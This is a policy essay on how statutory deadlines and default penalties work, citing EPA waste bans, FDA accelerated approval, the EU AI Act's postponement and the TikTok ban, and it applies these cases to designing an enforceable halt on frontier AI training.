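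- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for more than 400 financial rules within a year. By May 2023, agencies had written 224.

The R Street Institute's *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time* counted more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and attributed them to unrealistic dates and a lack of consequences.

The hazardous waste law itself offers a closer comparison, because EPA did the same kind of work under it but met only the deadlines backed by an automatic ban. For any waste that EPA listed after November 1984, the agency had six months to decide on a land disposal ban, but no ban would follow if it was late. EPA set standards for five of these wastes in the 1990 rule. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris* (1992) explains that the agency did not cover another 20 until June 1992, under a timetable it had proposed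 to settle a 1989 lawsuit. Other wastes still had no standards at that point.

This probably overstates what hammers achieve. EPA had limited staff and an obvious reason to put the hammered dates first, so some of the delay may have shifted to the other wastes. Wu argues more generally that penalties suit a shirking agency better than one short of resources, and would instead reward punctual agencies by relaxing judicial review of their rules. In this case, that would have removed the check that caught the weak standards for lead and chromium.

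Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that a hammer in a food-labelling law had a different benefit, as it pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened its position against both the food industry and other parts of the government. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, sees the same effect in Dodd-Frank's mortgage rules. Strict requirements for checking that borrowers could repay were due to take effect automatically 18 months after a new consumer agency opened. Lenders wanted workable rules before then, so they supplied large amounts of data. The agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. Lenders later defended the rules before the Supreme Court.

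The same act required the Federal Reserve to set a "reasonable" limit on debit-card fees but included no default figure. The Federal Reserve proposed 12 cents per transaction, then settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. Its rule was still in court 15 years later. Lipton argues that banks had nothing to lose by fighting such a rule, because without it there would be no limit.

Two rules from one act are weak evidence, and the debit-card example does not fit the argument very well. The lawsuits that Lipton describes came from merchants who wanted a lower limit. A strict default would have given them more reason to sue, because winning would have brought the default into force. The 14 petitions over hazardous waste also show that a hammer does not prevent legal challenges to a rule.

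Sylvester (2024) prefers ordinary deadlines if judges enforce them strictly. Some courts routinely order a late agency to act, while others weigh the missed deadline against other factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Strict enforcement would spare Congress from writing a default rule that might do harm. But a court order only makes the agency resume its work, and companies can carry on in the meantime.

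### A hammer for AI

Lipton expects Congress to be tempted to leave the difficult decisions about AI to an agency. The FRONTIER Act does this with outside verification, which never begins if the government licenses no verifiers. Congress could add a soft hammer and then a hard one. If no verifier had a licence a year after the bill became law, very large developers could train stronger models only under tighter security and with an unlicensed auditor. If there was still no licensed verifier six months later, they could not train stronger models at all. Developers would then want the licensing office to be well staffed and quick.

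This depends on developers finding the ban worse than the rule. Chemical plants produced waste every day and had to dispose of it. EPA estimated that its last rule would cost companies $350 million to $440 million a year, presumably much less than shutting plants down would have cost. But an AI developer that cannot train a stronger model can still sell the ones it has. The market leader might welcome a ban that preserved its lead and saved it the cost of the next training run, while companies further behind would badly want a rule.

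The rule also has to be one that developers can meet. EPA based its treatment standards on the best technology already demonstrated, so it could be fairly sure that compliance was possible. Nobody has yet demonstrated a way to show that a highly dangerous model is safe. A regulator with a year to write a standard could probably finish on time if it copied EPA and required the best safeguards any developer has used, but those safeguards might not be good enough. If it required proof of safety instead, developers might find the rule no better than the ban and would focus on persuading Congress to move the date.

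The waste bans were easier to enforce than an AI halt would be. Companies sending hazardous waste off site had to include a signed form naming its destination, and only certain facilities could take it. EPA still worried that companies would mislabel waste to get easier rules. An AI developer could likewise describe a training run as safety research or a minor update, and inspectors would need access to its computers to check. A ban on releasing models would also let developers keep using them internally, much as companies might have kept waste in tanks. Congress prevented this for waste with the storage ban, and an AI law would need to cover internal use and further training.

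Waivers for AI would have to be much shorter than four years, because METR's measurements imply that AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The conditions could carry over. A developer asking for 90 more days to complete its security work might have to show a signed contract for it, show that the cause of the delay was outside its control, and accept stricter limits on its models until the work was finished. It could renew the extension once.

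Finally, Congress applied its hammers only to wastes that EPA had already identified. AI's most serious dangers may come from capabilities that nobody has listed when the law passes. If the default applied only to the original list, regulators would have the least pressure to act on the newest risks, as happened with wastes that EPA listed after 1984.

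## Drugs approved on condition of later proof

US law lets companies start selling some drugs immediately if they agree to prove later that the drugs work. This is more lenient than the rule for hazardous waste, which companies had to treat by a fixed date or stop burying. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created this pathway, called accelerated approval, in 1992. An AI law could similarly let a developer release a model now and show by a set date that it is safe. FDA has granted hundreds of accelerated approvals, so there is good evidence of what happens when the proof is late or never comes.

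### Selling first, proving later

The FDA normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Accelerated approval is for serious or life-threatening conditions, where such evidence may take years to collect. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the company rely instead on an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer drugs, this measure is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

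The early evidence is often thin. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that FDA later confirmed. The trials behind them had a median of 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group.

After approval, the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the predicted benefit is real. FDA sets conditions for the trial, which may include a target date for finishing it. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA may withdraw the approval but does not have to. The approval does not lapse when the target date passes, so the company can keep selling the drug until FDA withdraws the approval or the company gives it up voluntarily.

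### How often the proof arrived

FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) counts every accelerated approval its drug centre had granted. Tibau and colleagues followed cancer approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers only cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group.

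| Count | Total | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, all drugs, June 2022 | 282 | 140 (50%) | 34 (12%) | 108 (38%) |
| Tibau and colleagues, cancer, August 2024 | 166 | 102 (61%) | 30 (18%) | 34 (20%) |
| Du and colleagues, cancer without a comparison group, August 2025 | 161 | 71 (44%) | 23 (14%) | 67 (42%) |

FDA has confirmed roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the approvals that have reached a final outcome. Confirmation does not necessarily mean that a drug was shown to extend life, since only a third of the confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' study showed that patients lived longer.

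Of the 108 pending approvals in FDA's count, 73 were no more than three years old. But many trials were late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of 278 approvals had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had missed its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

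Companies completed the studies they had agreed to at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). This figure covers ordinary approvals as well as accelerated ones, and a completed study may have been years late.

*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) gives an example of how slow a required study can be. In 2021, FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, and ordered a further safety study. About four years later, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. FDA has since identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine.

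### Makena's twelve years on sale

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The main evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women that ended in 2002. Of the women who took the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. But the trial had not shown that the drug led to healthier babies, which is the purpose of preventing premature birth. In 2006 FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring babies' health. FDA approved Makena in February 2011, after new data emerged about babies born a few weeks early, and required a larger trial.

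That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and took almost ten years. It failed in 2019. The babies were no healthier, and the drug did not even reduce premature births, the effect that had justified its approval. Makena stayed on sale for another four years.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the trial, from February 2011 to early 2019 | About 8 years |
| Deciding whether to propose withdrawal, to 5 October 2020 | About 1.5 years |
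| Deciding whether to hold a hearing, to 18 August 2021 | 10 months |
| Preparing for the hearing, to 17 October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing, report, final arguments and decision, to 6 April 2023 | Nearly 6 months |

The advisers initially split over keeping Makena on the market, almost a year before FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Request For Makena’s Withdrawal Goes Beyond Failed Confirmatory Trial*.

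*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the procedure that followed. The seller had 15 days to ask for a hearing and did so after nine days. FDA then took ten months to grant one. Over the next 14 months, the two sides argued about documents and procedure while Witten, the presiding officer, drew up questions and assembled a panel of experts. At the hearing, the seller conceded that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and the panel agreed by 15 votes to 0. The panel also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented premature births.

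The seller then offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily but, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*, wanted 21 weeks to wind down, about the length of a full course of treatment. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that FDA instead withdrew it immediately. The agency also withdrew eight generic versions (FDA, 2023).

### Why FDA tolerated the delay

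A company with an accelerated approval earns money from the drug while its trial runs, and a failed trial could end those sales. The company also runs the trial, so it has a good deal of control over when any bad results come out. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied approvals from 2012 to 2021, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive.

FDA had to go through a contested procedure to stop sales of Makena, and it had very little experience doing so. Fortune (2023) describes Makena as the first drug that FDA formally forced off the market after approving it on promising early data. In previous cases, companies had given in once FDA made its intentions clear. FDA had also revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections in 2011, but the drug stayed on the market for other uses.

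By the time the trial failed, doctors and patients had come to depend on Makena, the only approved drug for preventing repeated premature births. The seller used this dependence to argue for keeping the approval, saying that withdrawal would leave women at risk without a treatment. FDA replied that Makena was the standard treatment largely because FDA had approved it.

Approval also made better evidence harder to collect. A woman who can get an approved drug has little reason to join a trial in which she may receive a placebo, so the confirmatory trial recruited mostly in countries where Makena was not on sale. The seller later proposed another trial of perhaps 1,200 to 3,200 women and wanted to keep selling the drug in the meantime. The FDA thought a proper trial was not feasible in the US while Makena remained approved, and warned that it might still be unclear 10 to 15 years later whether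 the drug worked.

### The 2022 reform and the first withdrawals

Congress changed the law in December 2022. FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. By the day of approval, FDA must set the conditions for any required trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every six months, according to RAPS. Congress also replaced the old hearing with a simpler procedure of notice, a meeting, a written appeal and public comments. The company can also have a panel of advisers consider the matter if none has yet done so.

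The first of these changes has the best evidence. In Tibau and colleagues' study, the FDA confirmed approvals after a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already under way at approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Part of the difference may be that companies with money and a promising drug can start trials sooner. An early start also does not always bring a quick result. Makena's trial took almost ten years and failed in 2019, so it must have started before the drug's approval in 2011.

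FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) sets out the dates:

- **26 February 2021:** FDA approves Pepaxto on the basis of results in 97 patients.
- **7 May 2021:** FDA receives the main results of a confirmatory trial with 495 patients. The trial has failed, and patients on Pepaxto lived about five months less than those on the comparison treatment.
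- **22 October 2021:** The company asks FDA to withdraw the approval, and FDA cancels a meeting of its advisers.
- **13 January 2022:** The company changes its mind.
- **22 September 2022:** The advisers finally meet and vote 14 to 2 against the drug.
- **7 July 2023:** FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal.
- **23 February 2024:** FDA withdraws the approval.

The difference in survival was not statistically significant, so Pepaxto may not have shortened lives. But the FDA did not have to prove harm, because the company had failed to show a benefit.

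The formal procedure for Pepaxto took seven and a half months, compared with 30 for Makena. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* notes that this was the fastest of the three forced withdrawals. But 26 months had already passed between the failed trial and the proposal to withdraw the drug, and the reform sets no time limit for that stage or any later one. Pepaxto was also an easy test of the reform. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that, as far as FDA knew, the company was no longer selling the drug in the US, so few patients or doctors can have depended on it.

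Withdrawal is quickest when the company agrees. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a recent case. The maker of Zepzelca announced on 12 June 2026 that its confirmatory trial had failed. Patients on Zepzelca alone survived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. FDA withdrew the approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer at the company's request, 110 days after the announcement. The company kept its approval for another use, which probably made agreement easier. Even so, it had been able to sell Zepzelca for the withdrawn use for six years.

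Some trials are still late. In Du and colleagues' count, 18 of the 67 pending approvals (27%) had passed their deadlines by August 2025. The share was 34% in the inspector general's 2022 count, but the two groups of drugs differ and many of the approvals predate the reform. It is too early to say whether the reform has reduced delays.

### The case for approving early

The defence of the pathway is that some of these drugs are very good. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists pembrolizumab, used for melanoma and lung cancer, among the treatments that have become essential. Tibau and colleagues estimate that the pathway saves about three years. Many people with advanced cancer do not live that long, so a rule that required full proof first would have denied them the drugs.

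The FDA took a median of 2.2 years to confirm drugs that lengthened patients' lives, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Tibau and colleagues conclude that a late trial should make doctors and patients more cautious.

A strict expiry date would have interrupted some good treatments. If each cancer approval had ended after five years unless FDA had confirmed it, roughly two dozen of the 102 confirmed approvals would have lapsed for a time, since a quarter of them took more than 4.8 years to confirm. The rule would also have ended between eight and 15 of the 30 failed approvals sooner. Companies would presumably have worked faster under such a rule, so fewer confirmed approvals might have lapsed.

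Withdrawal can also be a mistake. The lung cancer drug Iressa failed its later trials and left the market. Researchers then found that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and FDA approved it again for them in 2015. FDA's discretion is useful in cases like this, because a drug that fails a trial can still help some patients.

### Provisional permission for AI

An AI law modelled on accelerated approval might let a developer release a model after it passes a set of capability tests, then give the developer 180 days to complete a full safety case. If use could continue after day 180, the developer would have little reason to hurry, and the regulator would have to start a procedure against a product that people were already using. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow about fourfold during a procedure as long as Pepaxto's and more than 300-fold during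 one as long as Makena's. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then, so an order covering only the original would achieve little.

The permission should therefore end on day 180 unless the regulator has accepted the safety case. This would sometimes interrupt a safe and useful service, just as a five-year limit would have interrupted access to some useful cancer drugs. But a developer can usually move its customers back to an older model, while a cancer patient may have no alternative. A dangerous model could also harm people who have never used it, whereas an ineffective drug mainly harms the people who take it.

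The 2022 reform suggests that the work should start before release. A developer could be required to hire its reviewers and begin the main tests before receiving provisional permission. Some tests would also be easier then. For example, to measure how much a model helps an attacker, researchers need a comparison group without access to the model, and such a group is harder to find once similar help is widely available.

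Dependence on a new AI model would probably grow faster than dependence on Makena did, because businesses can build a model into their products within weeks. A regulator could limit that dependence by capping the number of customers during the provisional period and requiring the developer to keep the previous model running. Customers would then know that the new model might be withdrawn.

Removing a model may be easier or harder than removing a drug, depending on who holds the weights. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off in minutes, but nobody can recall weights that are already public or stolen. FDA faced a mild version of this problem with Makena, because doctors could still prescribe other products with the same active ingredient. It argued that withdrawal would send those doctors a clear message. Such a message will not stop someone who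 wants a model's weights for an attack, so provisional permission should bar developers from publishing the weights and require strong protection against theft from the first day.

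## Deadlines moved or not enforced: the EU AI Act and the TikTok law

The FDA could leave an unproven drug on sale for years because the approval had no end date. A statute can set a fixed date to prevent this, but two recent statutory deadlines had little effect when they arrived. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems six days before the first of them were due to apply. In the United States, Congress banned TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the president declined to enforce the ban for a year.

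### What the EU postponed

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. A system can be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, run a quality management system and assess each system against the Act's requirements before selling it.

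A company that cannot meet these duties has to keep a particular product, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, off the European market, but it can go on training more capable models, so the duties are not an AI halt. The Act deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in a separate chapter that has applied since 2 August 2025, although fines for their developers only became possible a year later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the postponement did not affect that chapter. The high-risk rules are still useful evidence because they show what happened to a binding AI deadline that had been known for two years.

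### Why the standards were late

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards for the detail. If a company follows an official "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that these standards were late. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

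The Commission made its request more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the drafters started work while its text was still changing. National governments were also slow to set up the system for assessing products and the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In Europe, neither the standards organisations nor the governments faced any penalty for being late. Companies would have had to comply without the standards, so they pressed for a later date. Companies threatened by EPA's hazardous waste bans had instead pressed for workable rules.

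### A date that would have depended on the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the rules for Annex III uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and those for Annex I products 12 months after. That support could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. If the Commission had not confirmed this in time, the rules would have applied anyway on fixed final dates, or backstops.

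If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, the rules would have covered recruitment tools from 1 September 2027 and products from 1 March 2028. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for recruitment tools, because the backstop of 2 December 2027 would have come first.

The backstop made this a real deadline, because delay by officials could have postponed the rules only until then. Under the FRONTIER Act, such delay could postpone outside verification indefinitely. But the backstop arrangement left companies uncertain, since they might have had only six months' notice of when the rules would apply.

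Parliament and the national governments in the Council removed the condition and made the backstop dates the new deadlines. The adopted text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
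| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

Companies therefore got 16 more months for high-risk uses and 12 more for products, the longest delays possible under the Commission's proposal. The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they also mean the rules will not start early if the standards are finished sooner. The regulation requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time". It sets dates for some of them, such as 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products, but no consequence for missing those dates.

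### How the postponement passed

If Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a delay, the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses would have applied on 2 August 2026, whether or not anyone was ready. Those who wanted a delay therefore had to win votes in both institutions.

The pressure from the default produced a quick decision, but legislators did not keep the original date. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the product rules. They settled in May, Parliament approved the text in June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to DLA Piper. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

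When legislators reopened the law to change its dates, they changed other parts of it too. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to a separate set of rules and weakened a duty to train staff in the use of AI. They also tightened the law in places. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

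For some systems, the postponement is permanent. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, the tool would have had to comply from its launch. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final date, 2 August 2030. An AI halt with a similar exemption for existing models would give developers an incentive to rush out a model just before the deadline.

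### The arguments over the delay

Companies said they could not comply with requirements that had not yet been specified. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes their concern about reaching August 2026 without enough standards or guidelines. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks were pleased with the extra time.

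Legislators largely accepted this. In its statement on the May deal, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Parliament said the delay would ensure that standards and support were in place and prevent legal uncertainty. According to the regulation, keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs, and the changes as a whole do not lower the level of protection. The claim about protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when a job applicant rejected by a faulty system will lack safeguards that the original law promised.

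The digital rights group EDRi and other civil-rights organisations opposed the proposal, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The legal scholar Raposo criticised the changes from the other direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and believes the EU has only given itself more time.

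A rule can apply before its standards are ready, although the companies had a good point about the missing standards. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models took effect on time even though the Commission has not requested standards for them, and developers can use a code of practice instead. A code is a weaker substitute because following it does not create a presumption of compliance, and it suits a few large developers better than the many smaller firms that sell high-risk systems. Still, the EU could have prepared a temporary code for the most dangerous uses and kept the 2026 date for those.

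The delay may also make the next date less credible. In May 2026, Compliance Kit, which sells compliance documents, was still telling companies to prepare for August and not to bet on a postponement. Companies that ignored such advice saved money that others spent early on compliance, so more companies will presumably wait next time.

### The TikTok deadline

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, but it did not. Congress later passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which became law on 24 April 2024 and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell.

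From 19 January 2025, the TikTok law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, updating or hosting the app in the United States unless a "qualified divestiture" had ended Chinese control. The penalties grew with the number of users.

The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, which made 19 April 2025 the latest possible date. To extend it, the president had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a qualified sale, that the parties had made significant progress towards it, and that binding legal agreements were in place to complete it during the extension.

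TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld it, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide the case before the deadline. On 17 January, the justices unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). They found that it served an important interest, keeping China from collecting sensitive data on American users, without burdening speech much more than necessary.

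Two days later the law took effect and TikTok stopped working. Executive Functions' *Trump’s Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* recounts that the app came back after President-elect Trump promised an order to stall the ban. According to Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement*, the order that followed on 20 January directed the attorney general not to enforce the law and to assure companies that they had committed no violation. It did not use the extension in the statute. Four more orders followed, and the last of them, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, lists them all.

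| Order signed | Enforcement delayed until | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 75 days |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 75 days |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 90 days |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 90 days |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 38 days |

The last order ran for 120 days from its signing but overlapped with the previous one. Together, the orders delayed enforcement for 369 days after the law took effect, about four times as long as the one extension Congress had allowed.

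The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last order ran out. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX as managing investors. PolitiFact reports that ByteDance kept 19.9%. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) notes that the terms had changed since the two governments agreed on an outline in September.

Whether the deal met the law's conditions is disputed. The law rules out continued cooperation with ByteDance on the video recommendation algorithm. The White House says the new company controls the algorithm and security partners will monitor its retraining. Investors suing over the deal say ByteDance still owns the algorithm, runs TikTok's online shopping and marketing, and has a seat on the board. The law leaves the president to decide whether a sale qualifies, so the same president who had repeatedly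 postponed the ban also decided when ByteDance had done enough to end it.

The best defence of the delay is that it led to a sale and let millions of people keep an app that many relied on for income. An enforced ban might have ended in a shutdown instead, but Congress had already considered that risk when it settled on 270 days and one possible extension.

### Why nobody enforced the ban

Only the attorney general may investigate violations of the TikTok law and seek penalties. The September order calls any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it an encroachment on the president's powers. Attorney General Pam Bondi also sent letters to technology companies "irrevocably relinquishing" the government's claims against them, according to ABA Journal. Bondi reasoned that the ban would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the law should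 not be read to do so.

Presidents often decline to enforce a law in some cases because no government can pursue every violation. These orders went further and promised in advance that nobody would face a penalty. Rozenshtein argues that the Justice Department was not interpreting the law but "vetoing it after the fact". Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* warns that the same reasoning could cancel the effects of any law that deals with national security or foreign affairs. A law imposing an AI halt would almost certainly fall into that category.

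Congress could have held hearings, withheld money or passed a stricter law, but Executive Functions found it "utterly uninterested" in defending its powers. US federal courts could act only if someone with standing sued, meaning someone who had suffered a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. Lawfare, a legal publication, expected two possible plaintiffs, a rival app developer and a group of users worried about Chinese surveillance, to struggle to show standing, partly because judges would probably find the harm from surveillance too speculative.

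The first serious legal challenge came after the deal had closed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026) describes a suit that two software engineers filed on 5 March 2026. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and they say the extensions and sale were unlawful and cost them money. A former ByteDance employee who lost a job after the sale later joined the suit.

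The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, and that the suit was filed too late. Challenges under the law are due within 90 days, which the government counts from the order of 25 September 2025 and the plaintiffs count from the closing of the deal in January. The government is asking for strict enforcement of this limit after overrunning the law's 90-day extension by about nine months. In July the court left these questions to the judges who will decide the whole case, and by mid-November it had not ruled.

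Alphabet or Meta might have had a stronger claim than their shareholders, but Alphabet's app store carried TikTok, so Alphabet had little reason to seek a ruling that doing so was illegal.

### Changing a date and ignoring one

The EU changed its law openly and by the normal procedure, after eight months of negotiation. Both institutions voted, the old date applied until the new one replaced it, and a company that waits until December 2027 breaks no rule. In the United States, the TikTok ban remained law throughout, but the president issued orders not to enforce it, each of which needed only his signature. The companies that carried TikTok were, on a plain reading, violating the ban, and they relied on his assurance that they would not be penalized.

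A rule that makes a legislature slower to change an AI halt's deadline does not stop an executive from ignoring that deadline. The legislature should still be able to correct a deadline it learns is unworkable. A president who thinks a deadline is unworkable can ask the legislature for more time.

### Letting others sue

Congress could give other people the right to enforce an AI deadline in court, as some environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. It could also require the government to act by a set date, so that the government would have a clear duty that a judge could enforce.

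Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury. Everyone shares the risk from an unsafe AI model, and judges may find that risk even more speculative than the risk of Chinese surveillance through TikTok. The best plaintiff would probably be a competing developer that had obeyed the halt and was losing customers to one that had not. If every developer preferred to continue, no such plaintiff would exist.

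Lawsuits are also slow. *Tan v. Trump* had been running for nine months by early December 2026. A law could set short deadlines for the court and halt the disputed training while the case continued, but competitors could then use a weak claim to stop a rival's training.

### Requiring a supermajority to extend

A legislature could require a supermajority, such as two-thirds, to extend a deadline. This works only if the requirement is harder to change than the deadline. If the requirement is in an ordinary American statute, a later Congress can repeal it by a simple majority and then extend the deadline. A constitution, a treaty or a contract could protect it better.

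The EU already had a version of this safeguard. Under its treaties, the Council normally needs 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, to pass a law, and the postponement met that threshold. A higher threshold may not prevent a postponement either when industry and most governments agree that nobody is ready. If it did, it would keep bad deadlines in place as well as good ones. It would not have affected the TikTok extensions, because no legislature voted on them.

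### Letting liability build up

If penalties keep accumulating while the government isn't enforcing a law, companies have to worry that the next government might seek them. American law generally allows five years to seek civil penalties, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 would have about a year to pursue the earliest TikTok violations and longer for later ones.

This threat had some effect. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores in January 2025 and restored it only in mid-February, after Bondi wrote to reassure them. The hosting company Akamai warned its investors that there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability", according to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*. Companies might argue in court that they relied on official advice, but Brookings points out that judges rarely accept this defence from large firms with expert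 lawyers.

Even so, the companies went on serving TikTok. They may have judged that a later government would not seek enormous penalties for something its predecessor had approved in writing. Bondi's letters might also bind later administrations, though no court has ruled on this, and Lawfare notes that Congress could grant immunity retroactively, as it did for telephone companies in 2008. An AI law could forbid officials to give up claims in advance. It could also copy the EU's amended Act, which gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a five-year time limit for imposing fines that starts only when a continuing violation ends.

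Liability is a weaker deterrent for frontier AI because a developer that expects to lead the most valuable industry in history may accept a fine in 2030 as a cost of winning. Fines also cannot undo a catastrophe.

### Enforcement outside the executive

An AI law could give enforcement powers to state attorneys general or an independent agency as well as the president's appointees. If either had been able to seek penalties from the app stores under the TikTok law, Bondi's letters would have protected the stores much less. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave emergency orders to one cabinet member and limit what states can do.

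Independence is hard to guarantee in the United States, where recent Supreme Court decisions have limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal by the president. State agencies are more secure, but few have staff who can judge a frontier model, and they might reach conflicting conclusions about the same one. A state that is home to a large developer would also have a strong interest in that developer's success.

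The EU has a milder check for AI systems that only the AI Office may supervise. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, the office should reply within four months, either agreeing to act or explaining why it won't. The office may still refuse, but it has to do so in writing.

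## International agreements that restrict by default

President Trump delayed enforcement of the TikTok ban five times without asking Congress. An agreement between countries can be harder to relax, because it can require more than one government to consent before a restriction ends. For example, in 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, but arranged for them to return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

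Some draft international AI agreements would also make restriction the default, but none is close to adoption. Before talks on AI between American and Chinese officials planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress warned that no one should expect a treaty to result.

### How snapback reverses a veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto it. A permanent member can therefore normally protect a friendly country from sanctions. If Iran had broken its promises, Russia or China could have blocked any new penalty.

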